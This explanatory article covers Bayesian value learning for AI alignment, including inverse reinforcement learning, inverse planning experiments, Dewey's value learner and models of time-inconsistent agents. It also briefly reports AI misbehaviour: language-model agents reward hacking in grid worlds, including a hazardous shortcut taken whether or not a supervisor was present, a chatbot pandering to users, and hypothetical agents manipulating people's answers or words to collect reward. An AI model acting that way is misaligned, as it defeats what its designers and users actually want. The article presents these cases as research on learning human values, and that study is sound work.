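# Bayesian inference as a route to AI alignment: the case for it, the research it led to, and the criticism from within

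## Bayes's rule and the problem of learning what people want

Bayesian value learning is an approach to AI alignment in which an AI uses probabilistic inference to work out what people want from what they do. The researchers who developed it, mostly between about 2000 and 2018, modelled how preferences and beliefs produce choices. They then inferred the preferences from the choices using Bayes's rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Some of the same researchers wrote the sharpest criticism of the approach.

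The alignment problem is that an AI pursues the objective its designers gave it, which tends to differ from the one they meant because people cannot write down everything they care about. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the warning in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and adds the example of King Midas, who got what he asked for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model": people fix the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He thinks this works for chess but fails in the wider world, because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly.

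This is still true. According to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, slight errors in the objective can do unacceptable harm even in the easy case of one person with fixed, well-defined preferences. For example, a chatbot trained to say things that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests models on Boat Race, a grid with arrow tiles laid out in a circuit. The agent collects reward for stepping onto the tiles, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, stepped onto one tile, stepped back, and stepped on again. This was partly incompetence, since a stronger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, went round the circuit and collected more reward by doing so. But on another grid, with a shortcut through a hazardous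 area, all four models in the study took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. The stronger model averaged 25.80 on the visible reward there and 12.30 on the hidden score for what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao argue that giving models a complete list of safe behaviour is often infeasible because there is too much to list.

If nobody can write the objective down, perhaps an AI can learn it. Making that precise takes a little vocabulary from decision theory.

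### Rewards, policies and expected utility

A reward function gives every outcome or action a number for how much the agent values it. For example, Russell defines the whole task of playing backgammon with a reward that is zero until the game ends and then a number between −192 and +192 that depends on how it ended. Strictly, reward is what the agent gets at a single step, while utility also counts future rewards, but much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably.

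Most tasks involve a series of decisions, and the standard way to describe such a task is as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.) *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and where the ball lies. An action is a choice of club and shot. The transition probabilities make hard shots less likely to land where the player aimed, and the reward is −1 for each stroke.

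A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does, or with what probability, in each state: which club from which lie, for the whole course. To compare policies one needs expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a diner gets 2 units from a café that is certainly open and 3 units from a noodle shop that is open with probability 60%, and nothing from finding it shut. The noodle shop is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units in expectation, and the café is the better bet. With a sequence of decisions the sum runs forward in time:

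EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + the average of EU(s′, a′) over what may come next

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Murphy points out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that an agent that picks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards is following decision theory's principle of maximum expected utility.

Learning what people want reverses the problem of finding a policy for a given reward function. An observer sees some of a person's behaviour and tries to infer their reward function. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and cognitive scientists call their version inverse planning.

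### Bayes's rule and noisy choice

Bayes's rule is the standard way to reason from an effect back to its cause. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) · P(E | H) / P(E)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior. With two rival hypotheses it is easier to work in odds, because P(E) then drops out:

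posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The tutorial *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives a medical example. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes up positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4 after a positive result, which is a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%.

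The rule suits problems like this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains, it is often fairly easy to find the probability of an effect given its cause, but much harder to directly find the probability of a cause given its effect. A person's choices are effects, and their preferences are among the causes. The observer therefore needs a likelihood, which is the probability that the person would make this choice if they had those preferences.

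One answer would be that people always take the best option. That is too brittle. A diner who prefers café A and for once wanders into café B would have done something with probability zero, and a single slip would rule out the true hypothesis for good. The usual answer is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann-rational choice:

P(a) ∝ exp(α·U(a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To use the rule, take the exponential of α times each option's utility and divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Better options are likelier, every option has some chance, and a costly mistake is rarer than a cheap one. The number α sets how reliable the person is. In Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, α = 0 gives random choice and infinite α gives perfect maximization. Where choices have later consequences, expected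 utility takes the place of U. (Baker and colleagues write β for the same parameter.)

Now the two cafés. An observer considers two hypotheses about a diner: that the diner values A one unit more than B, or one unit less. The observer has no idea which, so the prior odds are even, and takes α to be 1. On the first hypothesis the probability of choosing A is

e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73

and on the second it is 1 / (e + 1) ≈ 0.27. The ratio of the two is exactly e, about 2.72, so every visit to A multiplies the odds that the diner prefers A by 2.72, and every visit to B divides them by the same amount.

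| Visits to A in a row | Odds that the diner prefers A | Probability that the diner prefers A | Probability that the next visit is to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 68% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 71% |

The last two columns show that the observer can be nearly certain of what someone values and still be mediocre at predicting what they do next. After three visits, the observer is 95% sure that the diner prefers A but estimates only a 71% chance that the diner will go there tomorrow. That estimate can never exceed 73%, however many visits the observer sees, because a diner who prefers A still goes to B about a quarter of the time.

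The prior matters less as the number of visits grows. An observer who began at 4 to 1 against A would be at 40% after one visit and 83% after three. More visits don't reduce the effect of α, the observer's assumption about how reliable people are, in the same way. Each visit multiplies the odds by e to the power α, so one visit at α = 3 is worth as much as three at α = 1, and at α = 0 the observer learns nothing from any number of visits.

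The example also assumes that the diner knows both cafés and that both are open, and it allows only two possible preferences. Real people hold false beliefs and give in to temptation, and a model that leaves this out can infer a preference from a choice that was a mistake.

### Three uses of Bayes

Bayes's rule does three separate jobs in writing about alignment, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

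An AI can use the rule to infer a person's preferences. This is the café observer's job, with whole reward functions in place of the two hypotheses. If R is a candidate reward function and the observer has seen the person take actions a₁ to aₙ in states s₁ to sₙ, then

P(R | the record) ∝ P(R) · P(a₁ | s₁, R) · … · P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Each factor comes from the policy a person would follow if R were their reward function, usually with softmax noise. In an essay on the method's pitfalls, Steinhardt and Evans note that this policy is hard to find in all but simple cases. An exact calculation would need it for every candidate R, so most work approximates. Steinhardt and Evans also stress that human values "are never directly observed", so nobody can check the inferred values against the real ones.

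Russell builds the same inference into what he calls an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows. The machine starts with a prior over that function and updates it as the two interact. Singapore AISI still lists assistance games as one way for an AI to learn a user's goals, but notes that researchers have not yet worked out what a user's "true" goals are when preferences are malleable or incomplete.

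Bayes's rule can also appear inside the model of the person. What people do depends on what they believe as well as on what they want. Baker and colleagues sketch a general scheme in which a person forms beliefs from what they can perceive and goals from their preferences, then uses both to make a roughly rational plan and act on it. Their own experiments used the simplest case, an agent that sees everything. Evans and colleagues represent a person's beliefs as probabilities over states of the world, which the modeled person updates by Bayes's rule.

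That puts one Bayesian calculation inside another. Suppose the diner starts out 80% sure that café A is open, then sees a dark window, which is nine times as likely if the café is shut. The odds that A is open fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9, or about 31%, so the diner walks to café B. An observer whose model includes the window learns little about which café the diner likes, while one whose model omits it treats the choice as evidence that the diner prefers B.

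Finally, theorists can imagine the AI itself as an ideal Bayesian reasoner, an idea from philosophy and decision theory. The agent in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a degree of belief in every relevant proposition, obeys the probability calculus, updates on what it senses, and has a utility function over the same propositions. Alignment theorists used this agent as a stand-in for a very capable AI whose design nobody yet knew. Nothing in this description requires the agent's utility function to depend on what people want.

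Accepting one of these uses doesn't commit anyone to the others. A pocket calculator can do the café sums without being an ideal reasoner. An ideal reasoner could have a fixed objective and never try to learn what people want. The observer can apply Bayes's rule to a diner who has never used it, provided the model describes how that diner really chooses. So evidence that people are bad at probability counts against modelling them as Bayesians, but has no bearing on whether an AI should use Bayes's rule to learn about them. The later sections take these uses in turn, starting with why inferring preferences looked so promising.

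## Why Bayesian modelling looked like a way into alignment

By about 2010, researchers in three fields were doing versions of the café observer's calculation. Machine-learning researchers wanted robots that could learn a task by watching an expert. Cognitive scientists wanted to explain how people guess each other's goals. A few people who worried about advanced AI wanted a machine that would allow that its own goals might be mistaken, and they found that the other two fields had already worked out much of the mathematics.

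### Working back from behaviour to reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They assumed that the agent behaves optimally and asked which reward functions would make its behaviour optimal. Far too many reward functions meet that condition to tell which one the agent has.

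Let π be the policy the agent follows. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, Ng and Russell proved that a reward function R makes π optimal exactly when, for every alternative action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is a list of the rewards in each state. P_π and P_a are tables of the chances of moving between states under the agent's policy and under the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state if the agent keeps following its policy. The condition therefore means that the agent's own action always leads, on average, to states at least as good as those the alternatives lead to.

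If every reward is zero, the left side is zero whatever the agent does, so the condition holds. A reward of zero everywhere therefore explains any behaviour, and so does any other reward that is the same in every state.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and they used rules of thumb to choose among the reward functions that fit. Their algorithm picks one for which the agent's actions beat the next-best actions by a wide margin, with a penalty that keeps most rewards at zero. A computer can find this reward function efficiently, but the agent's behaviour is no more evidence for it than for the others.

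Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up both the single answer and the perfect agent. They put a prior on reward functions and updated it with the likelihood

P(record | R) ∝ exp(α · Σ Q*(s, a; R))

The sum is over the states and actions in the record. This is the softmax rule again, where Q*(s, a; R) is the expected utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if R is the true reward function.

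The likelihood counts against the zero reward when the diner keeps choosing the same café. If every outcome is worth zero, every action is equally likely, so each visit to café A has a probability of one half. If the diner prefers A by one unit, the probability is 0.73. Ten visits to A in a row therefore raise the odds of that preference, relative to the zero reward, by a factor of about 45.

Other ties remain. A diner who values the cafés at 1 and 0 chooses exactly like one who values them at 101 and 100, and no number of visits will shift the odds between those two hypotheses. The posterior keeps both, in whatever proportion the prior gave them. (Ramachandran and Amir's own algorithm does worse than this. It treats the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1 as a constant, although it changes with R. As a result, adding the same amount to every reward raises a hypothesis's score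 without changing any choice.)

So the prior matters a good deal. Ramachandran and Amir suggest several, including one for worlds where most states have almost no reward and one for worlds with a few valuable goals. They also prove that, if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the same answer as picking the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero, so its rules of thumb amount to a prior.

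Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior with a random walk. It starts from an arbitrary list of rewards and proposes a small change, which it always accepts if the new list is more probable and sometimes accepts if not. The lists it passes through approximate the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir tested the algorithm on random worlds with between 10 and 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect expert, one that had stopped learning just short of the best policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, and the policies built on them were substantially closer to the best policy.

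But those experts were only slightly imperfect, and the learner knew exactly how the world worked. Ramachandran and Amir left open how well the inferred rewards would carry over if the learner's world differed from the expert's.

### People as a working example

Cognitive scientists could point out that people already solve a version of this problem. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2006) starts from experiments with infants. In one, infants watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach an object. After the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight, as if they had expected it to take the short route. In another, an adult switched on a light-box with her forehead. A week later, most infants copied this if her hands had been free, but only a few did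 if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself.

The obvious reading is that infants assume people act efficiently and infer the goal from that. Baker and his co-authors expressed this inference as a calculation and collected finer-grained data from adults. Sixteen observers watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting points. In one condition, the mouse always made a detour through the same unmarked spot. The observers at first expected it to take the direct route from a new starting point, but grew more confident of the detour with every run. A posterior should shift in this way when the prior favours a simple goal and the evidence repeatedly supports a complicated one.

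The larger 2009 study by Baker and colleagues compared several models. Participants watched "aliens" move around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with up to three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. In the first experiment, the animation paused partway and 16 people rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people predicted which route an alien would take from a new starting place.

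Three of the models used Bayesian inverse planning with different priors about goals: one fixed goal, a goal that can change along the way, or a final goal with a possible stop before it. The fourth was a simple rule that the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
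|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model's 0.97 was barely higher than the last-movement rule's 0.96. The models agreed on most trials in the first experiment, because it is easy to infer the goal of an alien walking straight at something. Their predictions differed when the alien's earlier path mattered. Suppose an alien walks around a wall instead of through a gap that was the quicker way to goal B, and its latest steps fit goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely, because an alien heading for B would probably have used the gap. The changing-goal model reproduced this judgment, but the last-movement rule could not, because it ignores the earlier path.

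No single prior fit best on every task. The changing-goal model best matched people's judgments about goals but poorly matched their predictions about routes, where they seemed to infer a planned stop. So the study is good evidence that people reason about goals in a roughly Bayesian way, and weaker evidence for any particular model of what they think goals are. Because the study measured agreement with observers, even a very close match to their guesses about an alien doesn't show whether such guesses are right about real human values.

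Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), extended the method to social goals. One of the co-authors was Owain Evans, who later led work on applying these methods to alignment. In their maze, a small agent wants to reach a flower or a tree, and a large agent may want one of those too, or may want to help or hinder the small one. They gave a social agent the reward

ρ · (expected reward of the other agent) − (cost of its own action)

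with ρ above zero for a helper and below zero for a hinderer. The observer has to infer both agents' goals at once, since it is impossible to tell help from hindrance without some idea of what the small agent wants.

Twenty adults judged the agents' goals in 96 clips. The inverse planning model's correlation with their judgments was 0.83, against 0.77 for a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents. The cue model was slightly better at recognizing that the large agent wanted the flower or the tree. But for telling helping from hindering, the inverse planning model's correlation was 0.73 and the cue model's was 0.44. The cue model also transferred badly to new scenes. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenes without a movable boulder, its correlation on scenes with one was only 0.42.

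Inverse planning also failed to account for some kinds of help. In one scene, the large agent pushes the small one towards a flower it has almost reached, then wanders off to the tree. People saw this as help. The model didn't, because the small agent would probably have got there anyway and the push took effort. People also help when success is unlikely, though the formula above gives them little reason to.

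That formula is relevant to alignment because a machine with a large positive ρ and a good estimate of what the other agent wants is close to what people hope a helpful AI would be.

### Goals that a machine can be wrong about

In alignment, the idea of uncertain goals came before the algorithms. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the problem, proposed as a design principle that an AI should treat its goals as probable and open to correction. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length essay, calls this "external reference semantics", meaning that the AI's current top-level goals are not "correct by definition". An AI whose goals were correct by definition would have to regard any change to them as a mistake. But if its goals are its best guess about something outside itself, a programmer's correction is evidence about that thing.

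Daniel Dewey supplied a formula in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He was arguing against building advanced AI as a reward maximizer. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* gives the example of an AI whose reward is human happiness, which could alter people's minds so that anything made them happy. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead, with probabilities that depend on what it has done and observed. In simplified notation, it picks the action a with the highest value of

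Σₕ P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Here h is a complete possible history of the agent's actions and observations, including future ones. For each history, the agent calculates the probability of each utility function U given that history, scores the history by each U, and averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. Then it averages over the histories that might follow from the action. LessWrong's *Value learning* compares the result to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general reasoner.

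*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that can take its owner's sandwich to work or home. Suppose the drone is 70% sure that the owner wants the sandwich at work, and that a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to work has an expected value of 0.7. If phoning first would reveal the right place but reduce the value by 0.1, phoning has an expected value of 0.9, so the drone phones even though nobody programmed it to ask.

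*Superintelligence 21*, a discussion of the value-learning chapter in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, contrasts a value learner with a reinforcement learner that gets its reward whenever someone says "friendly". The reinforcement learner would try to make people say the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of what people want, and a "friendly" obtained by trickery would be poor evidence. The same discussion raises the question of what prior such an AI should have, and over what kind of value functions. Dewey's formula works with any prior and doesn't specify which to use.

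How the agent updates P(U | h) matters a great deal. Suppose the drone treats its owner's answer on the phone as settling what is valuable, a correct delivery scores 10 at home and 6 at work, and the drone can phrase the question to get either answer. Under the formula, the drone does best by getting the answer "home". In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when agents that learn values have this problem, and designed an agent that is indifferent to which values it ends up with.

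Russell later condensed his own version of the hope into three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The second principle serves the purpose Yudkowsky had in mind, and the third leaves the learning of preferences to inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized the idea as the assistance game.

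In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded a project by Evans at Oxford called "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, gives the amount as $227,212 and describes the project's aims. Existing algorithms assumed that people plan and act optimally, but people choose worse routes than Google Maps, procrastinate and act on impulse. The project would develop algorithms that could learn people's preferences despite this behaviour, test them on real-world data, and compare the results with what people say they prefer. It would also investigate whether an AI could learn "the entirety of human values" in this way.

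A system that only predicts behaviour will correctly predict that a procrastinator will keep procrastinating. Evans wanted a system that could infer what the procrastinator would rather have done. He and his colleagues made a first attempt in 2016, when they published models of agents that make mistakes.

### How strong the reasons were

The difficulty of writing down human values was a strong reason to learn them in 2000, and it still is. To specify good driving by hand, as The Gradient points out, a programmer would have to list everything a good driver cares about and decide exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. But this difficulty doesn't favour Bayes's rule over other ways of learning values. A Bayesian also has to write down a set of candidate reward functions, and that set should include the right one.

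Behaviour looked like an almost unlimited supply of data, since people reveal something about what they want whenever they drive, shop or choose a café. But Russell's original definition of the problem, from 1998, also requires information about what the agent could sense and a model of its environment. The researchers supplied both in the experiments, but real records of what people do seldom include what they saw or believed at the time.

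Behaviour also covers only the choices that people have faced, while a powerful AI might bring about outcomes that nobody has ever had to choose between. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using the same Bayesian tools to address this gap by inferring some of a person's values from their other values, on the grounds that people want many things as a means to something more basic. The argument from plentiful data was therefore fairly good for familiar tasks but weak for the unfamiliar situations that worried alignment researchers most.

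The best argument for Bayesian inference in particular was that a posterior preserves uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Suppose one hypothesis has a 70% probability and another has 30%, and an action is worth +1 if the first is true and −10 if the second is. A learner that keeps only the likelier hypothesis will take the action, but one that averages over both will calculate an expected value of −2.3 and not take it.

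However, uncertainty gives a machine a reason to consult people only while it expects to learn something from them. This follows from a theorem in Ramachandran and Amir's paper. If the learner will get no further information about the rewards, its best policy is the best policy for the average reward function, so it behaves as if it were certain of that average. The sandwich drone without a phone flies to work at 70% just as it would at 100%. And none of this helps if the prior has left out the truth, because the posterior can then become very confident in a wrong answer.

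Bayesian modelling appealed to people who build models because the same mathematics covered both beliefs and preferences. To represent a person who changes their mind, wants to help someone else, or is wrong about which café is open, the modeller changes one part of the model and keeps Bayes's rule. This was an advantage over methods that only imitate behaviour, which don't represent mistakes separately. The approach also leaves the modeller a lot of freedom. Baker and colleagues point out that a complicated enough goal can fit any path, since one can always add another stop along the way. A Bayesian model limits this by giving complicated goals lower prior probability, but somebody still has to choose how much lower.

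Finally, people could start work straight away, which was a good reason to choose Bayesian modelling as a way of getting a field going. Dewey's agent sums over every possible future, which no computer can do for the real world, but anyone could program an agent in a small maze and check whether the inference worked. By September 2016, Evans's project had produced two papers, most of an online textbook (*agentmodels.org*) and an accompanying software library. Kumar reports that he and his colleagues hoped the textbook would bring people into AI safety, because they had heard that similar material had done so before.

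The toy problems were much weaker evidence that the method would scale to human values. The project's listed results at that point came from grid worlds, simple everyday scenarios and online surveys, although the plan had also included real-world data. Ramachandran and Amir's largest world had 1,000 states, and their sampler had to keep track of the optimal policy for every list of rewards it visited. In 2018 The Gradient still wrote that the challenge was scaling up inverse reinforcement learning to work with deep learning, and that the next problem to solve was extracting a reward without assuming that people act optimally.

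## Modelling a person who has false beliefs and gives in to temptation

The 2016 attempt by Evans and colleagues started from people who keep doing things they wish they didn't. One example is someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wants to quit. Suppose an observer models the smoker in the same way as the diner with the two cafés, with two hypotheses one unit apart, even prior odds and α = 1. Each day of smoking multiplies by e the odds that the smoker prefers to smoke. After a month, the observer is about ten trillion to one sure that the smoker would rather smoke than quit.

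Lowering α would make the observer less sure of the smoker's preferences, but it would explain the smoking poorly. The online textbook *agentmodels.org* points out that softmax describes random errors, whereas the smoker's error is systematic. Someone who smoked for thirty days in a row through random error should be just as erratic in everything else, and most smokers aren't. Evans and colleagues therefore modelled two specific failings, false beliefs and inconsistency over time, and had the observer infer them together with the preferences.

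### An agent as five unknowns

Evans and colleagues define an agent as a tuple, θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α):

- p(s) is what the agent believes at the start, as a probability for each possible state of the world. For example, the agent may be 85% sure that the noodle shop is open.
- U is the utility function.
- Y is the agent's type: whether the agent discounts the future at all and, if so, whether the agent foresees the effects of doing so.
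- k is how steeply the agent discounts.
- α is the softmax parameter, as before.

The new parts are Y and k, which come from hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience from psychology and economics. A reward that is d steps away counts for only

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value. Take k = 1 and count in days. A person choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55, and takes the $100. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, the comparison is 100/31 ≈ 3.23 against 110/32 ≈ 3.44, and the person prefers to wait for the $110. But once the thirtieth day comes, the $100 is available immediately and the person changes their mind.

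Exponential discounting doesn't have this effect. If each day of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, then $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, and the person prefers $100 to $110 a day later, whether the $100 would come today or next month. According to *agentmodels.org*, the economist Robert Strotz proved in the 1950s that, in continuous time, exponential discounting is the only kind under which the best plan never changes as time passes.

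A person whose preferences will reverse may or may not see it coming. Evans and colleagues capture this by adding the delay d to the expected-utility formula:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

To use this, the agent must predict its next action, a′. A Naive agent assumes its future self will weigh the options as it does now, so it computes a′ with delay d + 1. A Sophisticated agent knows its future self will treat that moment as the present, so it computes a′ with delay 0. Both agents choose their real actions with d = 0, so only the Sophisticated agent predicts its own actions correctly.

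### Alice, Beth and the donut store

Evans and colleagues set their main example on a small street grid with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut chain. One branch, D1, is slightly nearer to the starting point. The shortest route to the cafe passes the other, D2, but a longer route avoids it.

As an invented example of how the two types of agent behave, suppose a donut is worth 5, a meal at the café is worth 10, and k = 1.

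| Destination | Steps from the start | Value as seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donut store D1 | 4 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Donut store D2 | 5 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Café by the short route | 7 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Café by the long route | 8 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |

Alice is Naive. The café by the short route has the highest value, so she sets off that way. At the door of D2, a donut she could have at once is worth 5, while the café is still two steps away and worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in and has a donut.

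Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated. She knows that if she takes the short route she will end up in D2, so that route is worth only 0.83 to her. Going to D1, the nearer donut store, is worth 1.00 and taking the long route to the café is worth 1.11, so she takes the long route. If it were closed, she would go to D1. If a meal at the café were worth more than 15 to her, she could take the short route, knowing that she would walk past D2.

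Alice's walk is odd whatever she likes best. If she preferred the café, she should have gone there, and if she preferred donuts, she should have gone to D1. That makes it informative. With the donut still worth 5 and k still 1, Alice would have gone to D1 if the café were worth less than 8 to her, and would have resisted D2 if it were worth more than 15. So her walk puts the café's value between 8 and 15, unless she was moving almost at random. The same reasoning puts it between 9 and 15 for Beth. The posterior that Evans and colleagues computed has the same shape. Either the noise is very high or the agent is Naive and values the café more than the donut, but not too much more. (Their restaurants give one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can make some food especially tempting at close range.)

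Beth's route has another explanation if the observer can't be sure what she knew. If the Noodle Shop is shut, she may have wanted noodles, walked there, found it shut and carried on to the café. If the model assumes she was confident the shop was open, it needs a high utility for noodles to explain her path. If it assumes she didn't think the shop was open, the utility of noodles makes no difference, since she wouldn't have gone there for them anyway. The observer therefore can't work out how much Beth likes noodles without considering what she believed.

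### Running the planner backwards

The posterior over agents is Bayes's rule with θ as the hypothesis:

P(θ | a₀, …, a_T) ∝ P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) · P(θ)

The likelihood is the probability that an agent with these beliefs, utilities and habits would take this path. For the prior, Evans and colleagues gave each component an independent uniform distribution over a bounded range.

They wrote the agent as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution. An example from *agentmodels.org* shows how software can reason backwards through such a program. The program flips three coins, and the user adds the condition that exactly two come up heads. The software runs through all eight possible outcomes, discards the five that break the condition, and finds that the first coin is heads in two of the remaining three. The user doesn't have to work out a formula,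 because the software computes the answer from the description of the coins and the condition.

The agent program consists of two functions that call each other. The first picks an action at random, calls the second to compute the action's expected utility (EU), and weights that run by exp(α · EU), which gives the softmax rule. The second adds up discounted utilities, calling the first to simulate what the agent will do next. Alice and Beth differ only in the delay that this call gives the simulated future self, which is d + 1 for a Naive agent and 0 for a Sophisticated one.

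To infer θ from a path, the software runs the agent program for each combination of beliefs, utilities, type, k and α, and weights the combination by the probability of the observed moves under it. Evans and colleagues used WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller developed. WebPPL does this inference automatically for programs that call themselves, so a researcher can add a new bias just by describing how a person with that bias plans. This was an advance over methods that needed a new derivation for each model of the person.

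In this model, however, Alice "prefers" the café if she gives it a higher utility before discounting. At the door of D2 she wants the donut more, and the model treats that as temptation and the preference she set out with as her real one. Most people would probably agree about donuts, but the modeller made that judgment when writing the program, and Alice's path is no evidence for it.

A hyperbolic curve doesn't have to come from temptation either. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) derive one for people who are perfectly patient but can only forecast the future through noisy mental simulations. These people rely more on their prior expectations when an event is further off. If the noise grows in proportion to the delay, they choose as if they were discounting hyperbolically. An assistant might treat them differently from Alice, for instance by helping them forecast next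 month more accurately instead of keeping them away from donuts.

### Comparing the model with people

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people draw the same conclusions from these walks.

In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the agent was well informed about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The explanations came from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. For Alice, the highest-rated explanation was that the donut had tempted her. The other three were that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts and that the café was too far away. For Beth, the highest-rated explanation was that she was avoiding temptation.

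The second experiment removed the background information, so people saw only one walk and weren't told that the agent knew the area. The Noodle Shop was now shut in Beth's version, and in Alice's version the two donut stores could differ in quality. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. This time they mostly wrote about false beliefs and simple preferences: the agent didn't know that D1 was open, or liked D2 better, or had hoped for noodles. Explanations based on temptation were less common.

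The model also ranked temptation lower, and the worked example shows why. An agent with the right type takes Alice's walk only if the café's value falls in a narrow range, while a false belief about D1 explains the walk for a much wider range of utilities. A Bayesian observer should therefore be slower to infer temptation when ignorance would also explain the walk, which is a good feature of the model. The reported agreement between people and the model is less impressive, because it covers the three highest-scoring kinds of explanation when there were only four, and the remaining one was "other".

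In the third experiment, which gave the best-known result, 50 people saw three walks by the same agent on slightly different maps. The agent ate donuts twice and once took Beth's long route to the café. Simply counting meals suggests that the agent prefers donuts. A model without time inconsistency reaches the same conclusion and has to treat the long route as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and a higher probability if its prior made very noisy agents less likely. Of the 50 people, 54% also thought that the agent preferred the café.

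Nobody who prefers donuts would take a long detour around a donut store to eat salad, but someone who prefers salad may well eat donuts when every route passes the store. The model can therefore infer from one such detour that a person prefers salad, even if they ate donuts on two other occasions.

The agreement between 59% and 54% is weaker evidence than it looks, because 59% is a degree of confidence and 54% is a share of people. If every participant had been 59% confident, all of them would have answered "the café". The sample was also small. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, but if each of the 50 people gave one answer, 7 points is only one standard error and the margin should be about 14. A result of 27 people to 23 is then compatible with an even split. The experiment does show that about half of the participants based their answers on more than the count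 of meals, which is enough to reject the idea that people infer preferences by counting choices.

### Human judgment as the standard

Alice is a fictional character shown only as a path on a map, so there is no fact about what she really prefers. Evans and colleagues instead used people's opinions as the standard, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. Other work did the same, including *Learning Structured Preferences* by Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum, which tested a Bayesian model of preference learning on adult participants.

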